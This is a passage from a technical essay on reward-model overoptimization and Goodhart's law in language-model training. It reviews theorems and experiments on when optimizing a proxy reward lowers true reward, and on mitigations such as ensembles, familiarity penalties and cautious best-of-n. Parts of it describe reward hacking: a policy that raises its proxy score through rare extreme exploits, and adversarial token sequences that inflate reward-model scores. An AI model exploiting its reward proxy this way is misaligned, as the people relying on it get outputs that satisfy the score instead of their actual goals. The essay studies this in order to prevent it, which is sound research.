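| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

With exponential error, true reward reaches a plateau, which is the weak Goodhart's law. Once the threshold is above 1, even the best output needs a positive error to pass. Exponential errors are *memoryless*, meaning that the chance of an error being another 0.1 larger is the same however large it already is. Raising the threshold therefore removes the same proportion of good and bad outputs. The height of the plateau depends on the size of the errors, and would be 0.58 if they were ten times as large.

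With power-law error, true reward peaks at about 0.93, when roughly the top 8% of outputs pass, and then declines as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 2, a perfect output needs an error of 1 to pass and a worthless one needs an error of 2, which is nearly six times rarer. At a threshold of 101, they need errors of 100 and 101, which are almost equally common, so selection hardly distinguishes between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group becomes negative as the threshold rises, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. They also point out that the average value of the goal falls back only to where it would be with no optimization.

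Normally distributed error does the least harm. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group approaches zero as selection gets stronger, but extremely slowly, and the average goal value keeps rising.

The goal's tail matters too. If goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation within the selected group approaches 1, because most of the highest-scoring outputs are exceptionally good. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative.

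### How selective is safe?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from these results. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true reward. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), and selection can become counterproductive once α is smaller than about ε. With a correlation of 0.9, one can safely select roughly the top 49%, and with 0.99, the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

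The rule behind these alarming figures estimates where further selection may stop helping, which is far from the point where the goal would fall below its starting value. The rule is also cautious. In the table's power-law column, it would stop selection at the top 35%, although true reward keeps rising until the top 8%.

The rule also assumes an unfavorable kind of error. For normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate the safe limit as exp(−1/(2ε²)), so with a correlation of 0.99 it would be safe to select as few as about one option in 50 billion. In one of their examples with a power-law goal, harm begins at about one in 4 million, whereas the rule would have set the limit at one in 256. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have very different limits, which is good evidence for the second view.

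### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers of language models usually penalize KL divergence from the reference policy instead of selecting above a threshold. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely when the proxy has a heavy tail. Its Theorem 1 states that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

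When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference policy by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. Suppose that a fraction t^(−3) of the reference policy's outputs score above t. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy could produce them 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produced scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs, the average would still rise by about 15, but the divergence would be only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, making the high scores rarer and larger would not reduce the divergence in this way. The same thresholds and frequencies would raise the average by about 10, at a divergence of about 10, in both cases.

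Almost all the new policy's outputs are ordinary, so its average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has light tails, its average returns to the starting value as the divergence goes to zero. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart. The catastrophe is that a huge gain in the proxy brings no gain in the goal, not that the true reward falls below its starting value.

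The light-tail condition matters because, if the reference policy's outputs included rare disasters with a heavy tail of losses, the same trick could make the average true reward fall without limit while barely increasing the divergence. Optimizing the proxy would favor this only if the disasters also had very high proxy scores.

Theorem 1 shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, and the true reward might then grow too. They are more worried about training runs that hold the divergence at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can keep the divergence at that value by giving up some quality in its ordinary answers.

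Other penalties can discourage this trick more strongly. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare output common much more heavily. For the two policies above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, though not for power laws.

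They also trained a small language model on a proxy whose scores they had raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. This gave the proxy a heavy tail without changing its ranking of any two outputs. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, it generally rose and leveled off. The change would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. A heavy tail is therefore a particular danger for methods that also use the size of the scores.

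Kwa and colleagues find the same outcome for selection above a threshold as for KL penalties. If error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, as in the power-law column above. In a numerical calculation with log-normal error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw the average goal rise, fall and then rise again, though they warned that the calculation might be unreliable. Log-normal error meets the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so any second rise must eventually be followed by a return to the starting value.

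The outcome is much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward. If true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. It also grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, two reward models (the learned proxies that developers use to train chatbots). They gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or word fragments), and gave Starling another 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, but a chatbot is a more realistic reference policy than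 a random string generator.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also ran a search that altered tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a huge score with a modest KL divergence.

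This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and a light-tailed proxy only suggests that its errors are light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but heavier tails appeared when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences.

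In 2023, experiments by Gao and colleagues found that true reward declined under strong optimization. This is surprising if reward models have light tails and light-tailed error is harmless when it is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### Why independent error cannot cause a reversal

A short derivation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that X is independent of V among the reference policy's outputs. KL-penalized optimization multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/λ) and rescales. Writing E for an average under the reference policy, the new average true reward is

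E[V · exp((V + X)/λ)] / E[exp((V + X)/λ)].

The exponential splits into exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ). Because X is independent of V, the factor E[exp(X/λ)] appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels:

E[V · exp(V/λ)] / E[exp(V/λ)].

The error does not affect the average true reward, which is the same as if the developer had optimized the true reward with the same λ.

This average is never less than E[V]. To see why, pick two outputs at random, with true rewards V₁ and V₂. The one with the higher true reward also has the higher value of exp(V/λ), so the product

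(V₁ − V₂) · (exp(V₁/λ) − exp(V₂/λ))

is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance of V and exp(V/λ), so that covariance is not negative either. Hence E[V · exp(V/λ)] is at least E[V] · E[exp(V/λ)], and dividing by E[exp(V/λ)] gives the result. Gans proves the same inequality for a proxy with no error at all, and independence extends it to noisy proxies.

The policy also shifts toward outputs with high errors, which moves it away from the reference without making it any better. A developer who fixes the KL divergence instead of λ will therefore still improve the policy with a noisy proxy, but by less than with a noiseless one.

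The same holds for selection above a threshold, as in regressional Goodhart, because the chance of passing never falls as true reward rises. In best-of-n, an output with higher true reward is also at least as likely as a worse one to beat the other n − 1 outputs. None of these methods can cause a reversal if the error is independent, even if it is very large or heavy-tailed.

The derivation makes several assumptions:

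- Independence has to hold for each prompt and at the extremes, not just for typical outputs.
- E[exp(X/λ)] must be finite. With heavy-tailed error it is infinite and the formula for the KL-penalized policy breaks down, though the threshold and best-of-n arguments still work.
- Optimization must change an output's probability only through its score. Training a neural network can also change the probability of outputs that merely resemble high-scoring ones.
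- The true reward of each output must stay fixed. That may fail for a system that changes the people who use it, such as the recommender in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation.

### Errors tied to low true reward

If all these assumptions except independence hold, a reversal can occur only if some worse outputs are more likely to be selected than some better ones. The proxy must therefore overrate poor outputs by more, or more often, than good ones.

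For KL-penalized optimization, Gans derives the extra factor that dependence introduces. In the notation used here it is E[exp(X/λ) | V = v], the average of exp(X/λ) among outputs with true reward v. The optimizer in effect gives those outputs a score of

v + λ · log E[exp(X/λ) | V = v].

When λ is large and optimization is weak, the second term is close to the proxy's average error at a given level of quality. As λ shrinks, optimization gets stronger and the term approaches the proxy's largest overestimate at that level. The outcome therefore depends less on the proxy's average errors and more on its worst overestimates.

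For example, suppose half of a model's outputs are good (V = 1) and the proxy correctly scores them 1. The other half are worthless (V = 0), and the proxy scores half of these at 2 and half at −2. The average error is zero for both kinds of output, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.33.

| λ | Effective score, good outputs | Effective score, worthless outputs | Average true reward |
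|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.83 | 0.04 |

The reversal begins at a λ of about 1.64, where the effective score of the worthless outputs overtakes that of the good ones. No error is larger than 2, so heavy tails do not cause the reversal. Heavy-tailed independent error at worst returns the goal to its starting value, while small errors that overrate worthless outputs can reduce it almost to zero.

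Kwa and colleagues give a related example with normal error. True reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except where true reward lies between −1 and 1, where its error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Under a very strict threshold, nearly every output that passes comes from this band, so the average true reward cannot end above 1. With independent error of the same size, the average would grow without limit. If the noisy band ran from −2 to −1 instead, the average would end at −1, below its starting value of 0.

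The earlier examples of reversal also have this pattern. In Gans's three-answer example, the errors from the best answer to the worst are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24. The shared-resource model also produces the pattern, because reaching the highest proxy scores requires giving up what the proxy leaves out. The first two views are therefore connected. Competition for resources is one reason a proxy's errors would be largest where the true reward is low, but an incomplete proxy without that competition may have harmless errors.

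*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 analysis of which reward errors do harm in a common method of reinforcement learning, finds that outputs scoring below the policy's initial average proxy reward generally do not become more likely. A proxy can therefore overrate a terrible output without much consequence if the output still scores below that average. Outputs that closely resemble high-scoring ones can be an exception.

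*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that weak optimization, meaning a small enough amount of reweighting, raises the true reward whenever the proxy predicts it with a smaller mean squared error than the best constant guess. This holds even if the errors depend on the true reward. The condition is not necessary. The proxy in the table fails it badly, yet weak optimization still helps because the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward.

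### How bad dependent error can be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove only one theorem that doesn't assume independence, and it covers the infinite case. In its setting, true reward is never above zero and averages −1, and very bad outputs are exponentially rare. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, and differs only in its power-law tail, which is slightly heavier for worse outputs. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward eventually falls without limit.

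Measuring the average and spread of the proxy's error at each level of quality would reveal nothing wrong. But the average true reward falls very slowly. Ignoring constants, it falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the threshold, so it would take a threshold of about 10⁴³ to reach −10. By the theorem, harm can be unlimited in principle, but this example would not produce severe harm under any realistic amount of selection.

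In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a case in which dependence between error and true reward causes harm much sooner. True reward is exponential with a mean of 1. The error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger when true reward is smaller. As the threshold m rises, the selected group's average true reward falls below the original mean and toward 0, the lowest possible value. It falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail.

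Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that, contrary to what one might expect, the fall is faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is true for a given threshold, but fewer outputs pass that threshold when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears in the limit if we compare cases by the fraction of outputs selected, because the average true reward of the selected group is then about equal to that fraction, whatever the value of b.

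In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal has the larger variance. The average goal rises without limit, whatever their correlation. They call this *benign* Goodhart, because the proxy becomes less informative within the selected group while the goal keeps improving. They conclude that dependence between goal and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed.

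That conclusion is too broad. If the error had a larger variance than the goal and a strong enough negative relationship with it, optimization would lower the goal's average value. For jointly normal variables, this can happen only if the proxy and goal are negatively correlated before optimization, so checking their correlation on ordinary outputs would reveal the problem. For other distributions, that check can fail. The proxy in the table of good and worthless outputs has light-tailed errors and a positive correlation with the true reward, yet strong optimization still causes a reversal.

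Majka and El-Mhamdi also redefine the labels. They call Goodhart's law strong if the goal goes to its minimum, and weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. The earlier case of an evenly spread goal with power-law error is strong under the 2024 definition and weak under the 2025 one. A strong result under the 2025 definition is a reversal unless the goal was already at its minimum, but a strong result under the 2024 definition may not be.

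This matters for Maier and colleagues' claim that harmful overoptimization is a plausible default. They argue that a developer can avoid the strong regime only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal. They consider this unlikely for a general-purpose system, because its errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They add that nobody can measure the error's tail because nobody can write down the true goal. But a thick tail alone only returns the goal to its starting average. For reversal to be the default, the outputs that the proxy overrates most must also tend to be worse than that average, and a thick tail is no evidence that they are.

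## The view that reversal is an avoidable error of estimation

In the earlier example of good and worthless outputs, every output that scored 2 was worthless. A developer who checked a few of them would discover this and could replace each score with the average true reward of the outputs that receive it. Scores of 1 would stay the same, while scores of 2 and −2 would both become 0. Strong optimization would then select a good output every time, even though the developer has not weakened the optimization or added anything to what the proxy measures. On the third view, most reversals are like this one and happen because the optimizer treats uncertain scores as accurate.

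The corrected score is a *posterior mean*, the true reward one should expect from an output given all the evidence so far. For any policy chosen on that evidence, the average posterior mean equals the expected true reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this equality in one of its proofs. Optimizing a posterior mean should therefore not cause a reversal, because optimization cannot lower the average posterior mean and so cannot lower the expected true reward. This holds however strong the optimization is and whichever outputs the original proxy overrated.

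This kind of discounting matters most when the evidence is better for some outputs than for others. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary outputs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy's error on them has a standard deviation of 0.5. The true rewards of strange outputs average −1, also with a standard deviation of 1, but the proxy's error on them has a standard deviation of 3. If rewards and errors are normally distributed, an ordinary output that scores 2 has a posterior mean of 1.6, and a strange output that scores 5 has a posterior mean of −0.4. Discounting therefore ranks the ordinary output higher despite its lower raw score. If all outputs came from one population and had equally noisy scores, discounting would shrink every score toward the same average and leave the ranking unchanged.

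The guarantee holds on average over the possibilities the developer considers, so a particular run can still end badly. It also fails if the developer's beliefs are wrong.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among the relevant responses without knowing anything about their rewards. The developer then learns the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses and chooses a new policy within a KL divergence of K. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain over the starting point is at most

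σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A KL budget of K limits the gain in average reward because high rewards are rare under the reference policy. If rewards under that policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, raising their average by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²), so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The developer can at most find the best of the 2pM relevant responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

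The probability p represents how well feedback carries over from one prompt to another. If p is 0.001, 300,000 comparisons provide about 600 relevant responses per prompt and support a gain of at most 3.6σ. Doubling the comparisons raises this limit to only 3.8σ.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In this example, log(pM) is 5.7, which by the usual formula corresponds to best-of-n with about 800 samples. But p is a stylized quantity that a developer cannot easily measure, so the advice is more useful as a rule for how K should grow with the amount of data. When the number of comparisons increases tenfold, K should increase by about 2.3 units of KL divergence.

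They also prove that some dataset and proxy achieve a gain of the same order as the limit, even if the comparisons are noisy. In their construction, the developer compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and uses the posterior mean as the proxy. With that proxy, the true reward levels off once the KL budget exceeds what the data can support. The theorem therefore does not show that exceeding the recommended budget causes a decline. The true reward declines only if the proxy gives high scores that the data do not support.

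### A test with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the predicted effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to compare pairs of responses to chatbot prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached. They repeated this with the exponential reweighting that solves the KL-penalized problem.

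The peak rose roughly in line with √(log M). Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, this formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for a formula based on √M and 57% for one based on M.

The exact shape is less certain. A formula based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the same case, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, a range narrow enough that it is almost a straight line in log M. √(log M) fits the two larger proxies better, and both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns to more data.

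The law describes the height of the peak but little of what happens after it. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues picked the best n in hindsight, using the true reward. Two proxies with the same peak would count as equally good even if one then leveled off and the other fell below its starting point.

Scarce preference data is therefore a warning sign of reversal, but is not enough to predict it. With fewer comparisons, the true reward peaks lower, so a smaller drop would return it to its starting value. Based on the model, the useful amount of optimization is probably smaller too. Whether the true reward then falls below its starting value depends on the outputs that the comparisons did not cover.

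### Scores that allow for error

A developer who cannot calculate a posterior mean can instead use a deliberately low estimate, a cautious score that never exceeds the true reward. Optimizing this score does not lower its average, so the average true reward after optimization is at least the average score under the reference policy. The average true reward can therefore fall by no more than the average amount by which the score underestimates the reference policy's outputs. If that amount is 0.1, the average true reward can fall by at most 0.1. A good cautious score must avoid overestimates everywhere and be nearly accurate on ordinary outputs.

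One way to approximate such a score is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score one answer 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and another 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The first answer has the higher average because one model scored it far above the rest, but the second wins under the other two rules.

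Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons in some runs. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, true reward did not decline under either cautious rule, but it did under the simple average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

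The lowest-score rule works only if at least one model does not overestimate the output. Models that share training data and a pretrained base may all make the same mistake, and adding more such models would not fix it. In a later study, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, need only one reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The prediction error is usually larger for unfamiliar responses, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used similar prediction errors for the opposite purpose, to reward agents for exploring new situations.

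They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested the method on answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each table entry gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of samples, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
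| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.5% improvement, but this relative figure compares peak accuracy with the penalty to final accuracy without it. With 512 samples, the methods differ by 9.6 percentage points.

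On the two harder tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar response. That fits the third view, since a developer should give little weight to a score that contains little information.

These numbers measure declines from the peak, but a decline is a reversal only if accuracy falls below that of a single response, which Yu and colleagues show only on graphs. The fall to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is very probably a reversal. Otherwise, the language model would answer fewer than 1.7% of the questions correctly with a single response, yet 22.9% when the penalty alone selects the response.

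Part of the benefit on GSM8K comes from formatting. The instructions require the final answer in a particular form, and typical responses use it. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong calculation that did not use the required form. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. Familiarity is a good guide to quality here because most typical responses are correct, and it would be less useful if they were usually wrong.

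Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty improves on plain best-of-n, but in a very simplified setting. Responses are normally distributed vectors, and both the true reward and the proxy are linear functions of them. The two functions differ only in directions that don't affect the true reward, and the prediction error accurately measures how far a response extends in those directions.

The error here is independent and light-tailed, so plain best-of-n never lowers the true reward. It achieves a fixed fraction of the best available true reward, about 71% if the error varies as much as the true reward. The theorem therefore shows that caution can make an improvement larger, but it does not explain how caution prevents the declines in the experiments.

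### Drawing more samples without optimizing harder

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a form of best-of-n in which extra samples do not add optimization pressure. The method draws n outputs, keeps the fraction 1/M with the highest proxy scores, and returns one of those at random. Here M is a setting of the method, not a number of comparisons. With n = 1,000 and M = 20, the method picks at random from the top 50. No output becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, however many samples the developer draws.

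Suppose a proxy ranks outputs perfectly except that it places the worst 5% above everything else. It orders 90.5% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-100 returns one of the terrible outputs 99.4% of the time, whenever the sample contains at least one. Choosing at random from the proxy's top 20% returns a terrible output only a quarter of the time, and otherwise returns one of the best. With many samples, an output chosen this way beats a randomly drawn one 70% of the time. The rate drops to 50% if the developer keeps the top 10%, and to 2.5% with the top 5%. More samples do no harm, but the developer still has to choose the share to keep well.

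Sriraman and Block prove that the method's shortfall against any chosen comparison policy is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

- a measure of how much the comparison policy relies on outputs that it produces more than M times as often as the reference policy does;
- M · ε, where ε is essentially the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that the proxy ranks wrongly;
- 1/n.

None of these terms grows with n. In their corresponding bound for plain best-of-n, the error term grows in proportion to n.

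Their argument also gives a condition for avoiding reversal. With many samples, the method's output beats an ordinary output at least 1 − 1/(2M) − M · ε of the time. This bound is at least half if ε is no more than (M − 1)/(2M²), which is 4.5% for M = 10. The limit on ε is highest at M = 2, where it is 12.5%. Coste and colleagues' reward models agreed with only 60% to 75% of their validation labels. Even if noisy labels explain some of the disagreement, error rates near 25% are too high for this guarantee. The method may still work well with such models, but Sriraman and Block report no experiments.

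The guarantee also covers only the *win rate*, which is how often an output beats an ordinary one. A slightly worse output and a disastrous one each count as one loss. A policy could therefore win 95% of comparisons while its average true reward fell far below the starting point. Sriraman and Block prove that average reward can fall short by an arbitrarily large amount even when the ranking error is small.

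### Does leaving something out imply disaster?

If the third view is right, an incomplete proxy need not lead to disaster. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, full optimization drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, but showing that the outcome is bad requires a further premise. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that their compactness condition is the wrong one.

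In Neth's example, a world contains happiness x and beauty y, and its utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimizing happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. This is a severe loss for a world that started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain for one that started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is not enough to predict a reversal.

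Compactness is also too strong a condition, because reversals can happen without it. Suppose we rescale utility to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks worlds. The optimizer still ends at the same place, and anyone who started at (3, 3) is still worse off. But compactness now fails, because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible level.

The best reply is Neth's own replacement premise, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If the premise holds, fully optimizing the proxy must cause a reversal. It requires only a judgment about which worlds are better, not an exact utility scale. Neth's example is a university department that rewards the number of papers its members publish. If the papers now have some significance, and no number of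 insignificant papers could make up for losing it, maximizing the number of papers leaves the department worse off.

This reply succeeds, but its premise already contains much of its conclusion. Actual Balance is true at (3, 3) and false at (2, 2), so it cannot show that incomplete proxies usually cause reversals. It is useful because people can often judge whether it holds before they optimize anything, by comparing the present with the best alternative that lacks the omitted feature. It applies only to the end point of full optimization, not to how soon the harm would begin.

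An optimizer that allowed for its proxy being incomplete could avoid the bad end point. Suppose it models utility as x + b·y and gives b equal chances of being 0 or 2. The expected utility is then x + y, and the best choice is about (3.32, 3.32), which improves on both starting points. If it instead treated b as certainly 0, it would give up all the beauty for a little more happiness.

### Goals missing from the feedback

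Estimation cannot recover a goal that doesn't affect the feedback unless the developer already suspects that the goal matters. If the people who compare worlds can see happiness but not beauty, their choices depend only on happiness (x). With 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, the proxy would rank worlds by x more accurately, but optimizing it would still take the world from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0).

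An ensemble would not help either, because all its members learn from the same comparisons. They would agree that more happiness is better, and their agreement would look like confidence. Neth makes the same point about using several proxies at once, since together they can still miss something that nobody can measure. Sriraman and Block's guarantee would not apply, because it assumes that the proxy usually ranks ordinary outputs correctly by the full goal.

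If worlds without beauty are unusual, a penalty for unfamiliar outputs might reduce the damage by keeping the policy close to ordinary outputs. The penalty would not improve the estimate of the goal, and it would not protect against harmful outputs that looked ordinary.

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the same large reward model labels the training comparisons and measures the final result, so the feedback leaves out nothing that counts toward the true reward. These experiments are good evidence about errors that come from limited data or a small proxy, but they cannot test whether feedback captures what people want.

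Collecting more of the same feedback could help separate the two causes. If a reversal shrinks as comparisons accumulate, poor estimation was probably responsible. If it persists when the proxy predicts the raters' choices almost perfectly, including among the highest-scoring outputs, the raters are probably failing to see or reward something that matters. Detecting that second kind of reversal requires a measure of the goal that does not come from the same raters.

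## Do measured overoptimization curves fall below the starting point?

An overoptimization curve plots true reward against optimization pressure as the proxy reward rises. To draw one, researchers need a second measure of quality that the optimizer doesn't use. They have to apply it at many levels of pressure, including once before any optimization to get a baseline. Without that baseline, a curve can show that stopping sooner would have been better, but it can't show that the optimization made true reward lower than it was at the start.

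### A gold reward model in place of people

Asking people for this many judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a *gold reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter model whose scores counted as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues follow the same design.

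They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one. The initial policy was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to imitate answers written by people. A gold score below zero therefore means that the optimized policy scores worse than this fine-tuned model, not that it scores worse than raw GPT-3.

The gold score also comes from a model, so it can differ from a person's judgment. One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single draw from the policy produced a ramble about mussels. The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" among 10 draws (gold score 0.48), one about tornadoes among 100 (−0.34), and one about potholes among 30,000 (0.55). A person would say that only the sponge answer was right, but the pothole answer got the highest gold score. Averages over many questions are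 much smoother than this, but a curve that stays above zero on the gold model's scale might fall below zero if people scored the answers.

### Where the fitted curves return to zero

With both methods, the gold reward rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

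The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike the ones it learned from. β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger.

These formulas also give the point where the gold reward returns to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and, because KL is d², 4 times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero where log d = α/β, which is e times the peak's d and e² (about 7.4) times its KL. Neither ratio depends on α or β, so in these fits the peak's position alone determines where the reward returns to zero.

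| KL, as a multiple of the peak's | Share of the peak gain left, best-of-n | Share left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

The curves are flat near the top, so a developer can go to twice the peak's KL and keep most of the gain. The two columns are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

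For best-of-n, KL grows only as the logarithm of the number of samples, so the gold reward takes far more samples to return to its starting value of zero than to peak. If it peaks at 1,000 samples, it returns to zero at about 50 billion. If it peaks at 100, it returns to zero at about 5 million, and if it peaks at 10, at about 740. Falling below the starting point is therefore a practical concern for best-of-n only when the proxy is so poor that the gold reward peaks after a handful of samples.

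All of this extrapolates from a fitted formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples (a KL of about 6), before testing its predictions on runs of up to 60,000 samples (a KL of about 10). If the curve peaks at 1,000 samples, the formula has it crossing the starting point at a KL of about 24, where nobody has tested it. The formula must also fail eventually if there are finitely many possible outputs, because it falls without limit, while best-of-n can't score lower than the worst output.

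On the same fit, a run of 60,000 samples ends below zero only if its gold reward peaked by about 32 samples, and a run of 1,000 samples only if it peaked by about 11. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward as rising and then falling, but do not say which runs, if any, ended below zero. Their paper is the standard evidence that proxies can be overoptimized, but it establishes only that the gold reward declines from its peak.

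Some of their other findings bear on how easily a run could reach the crossing:

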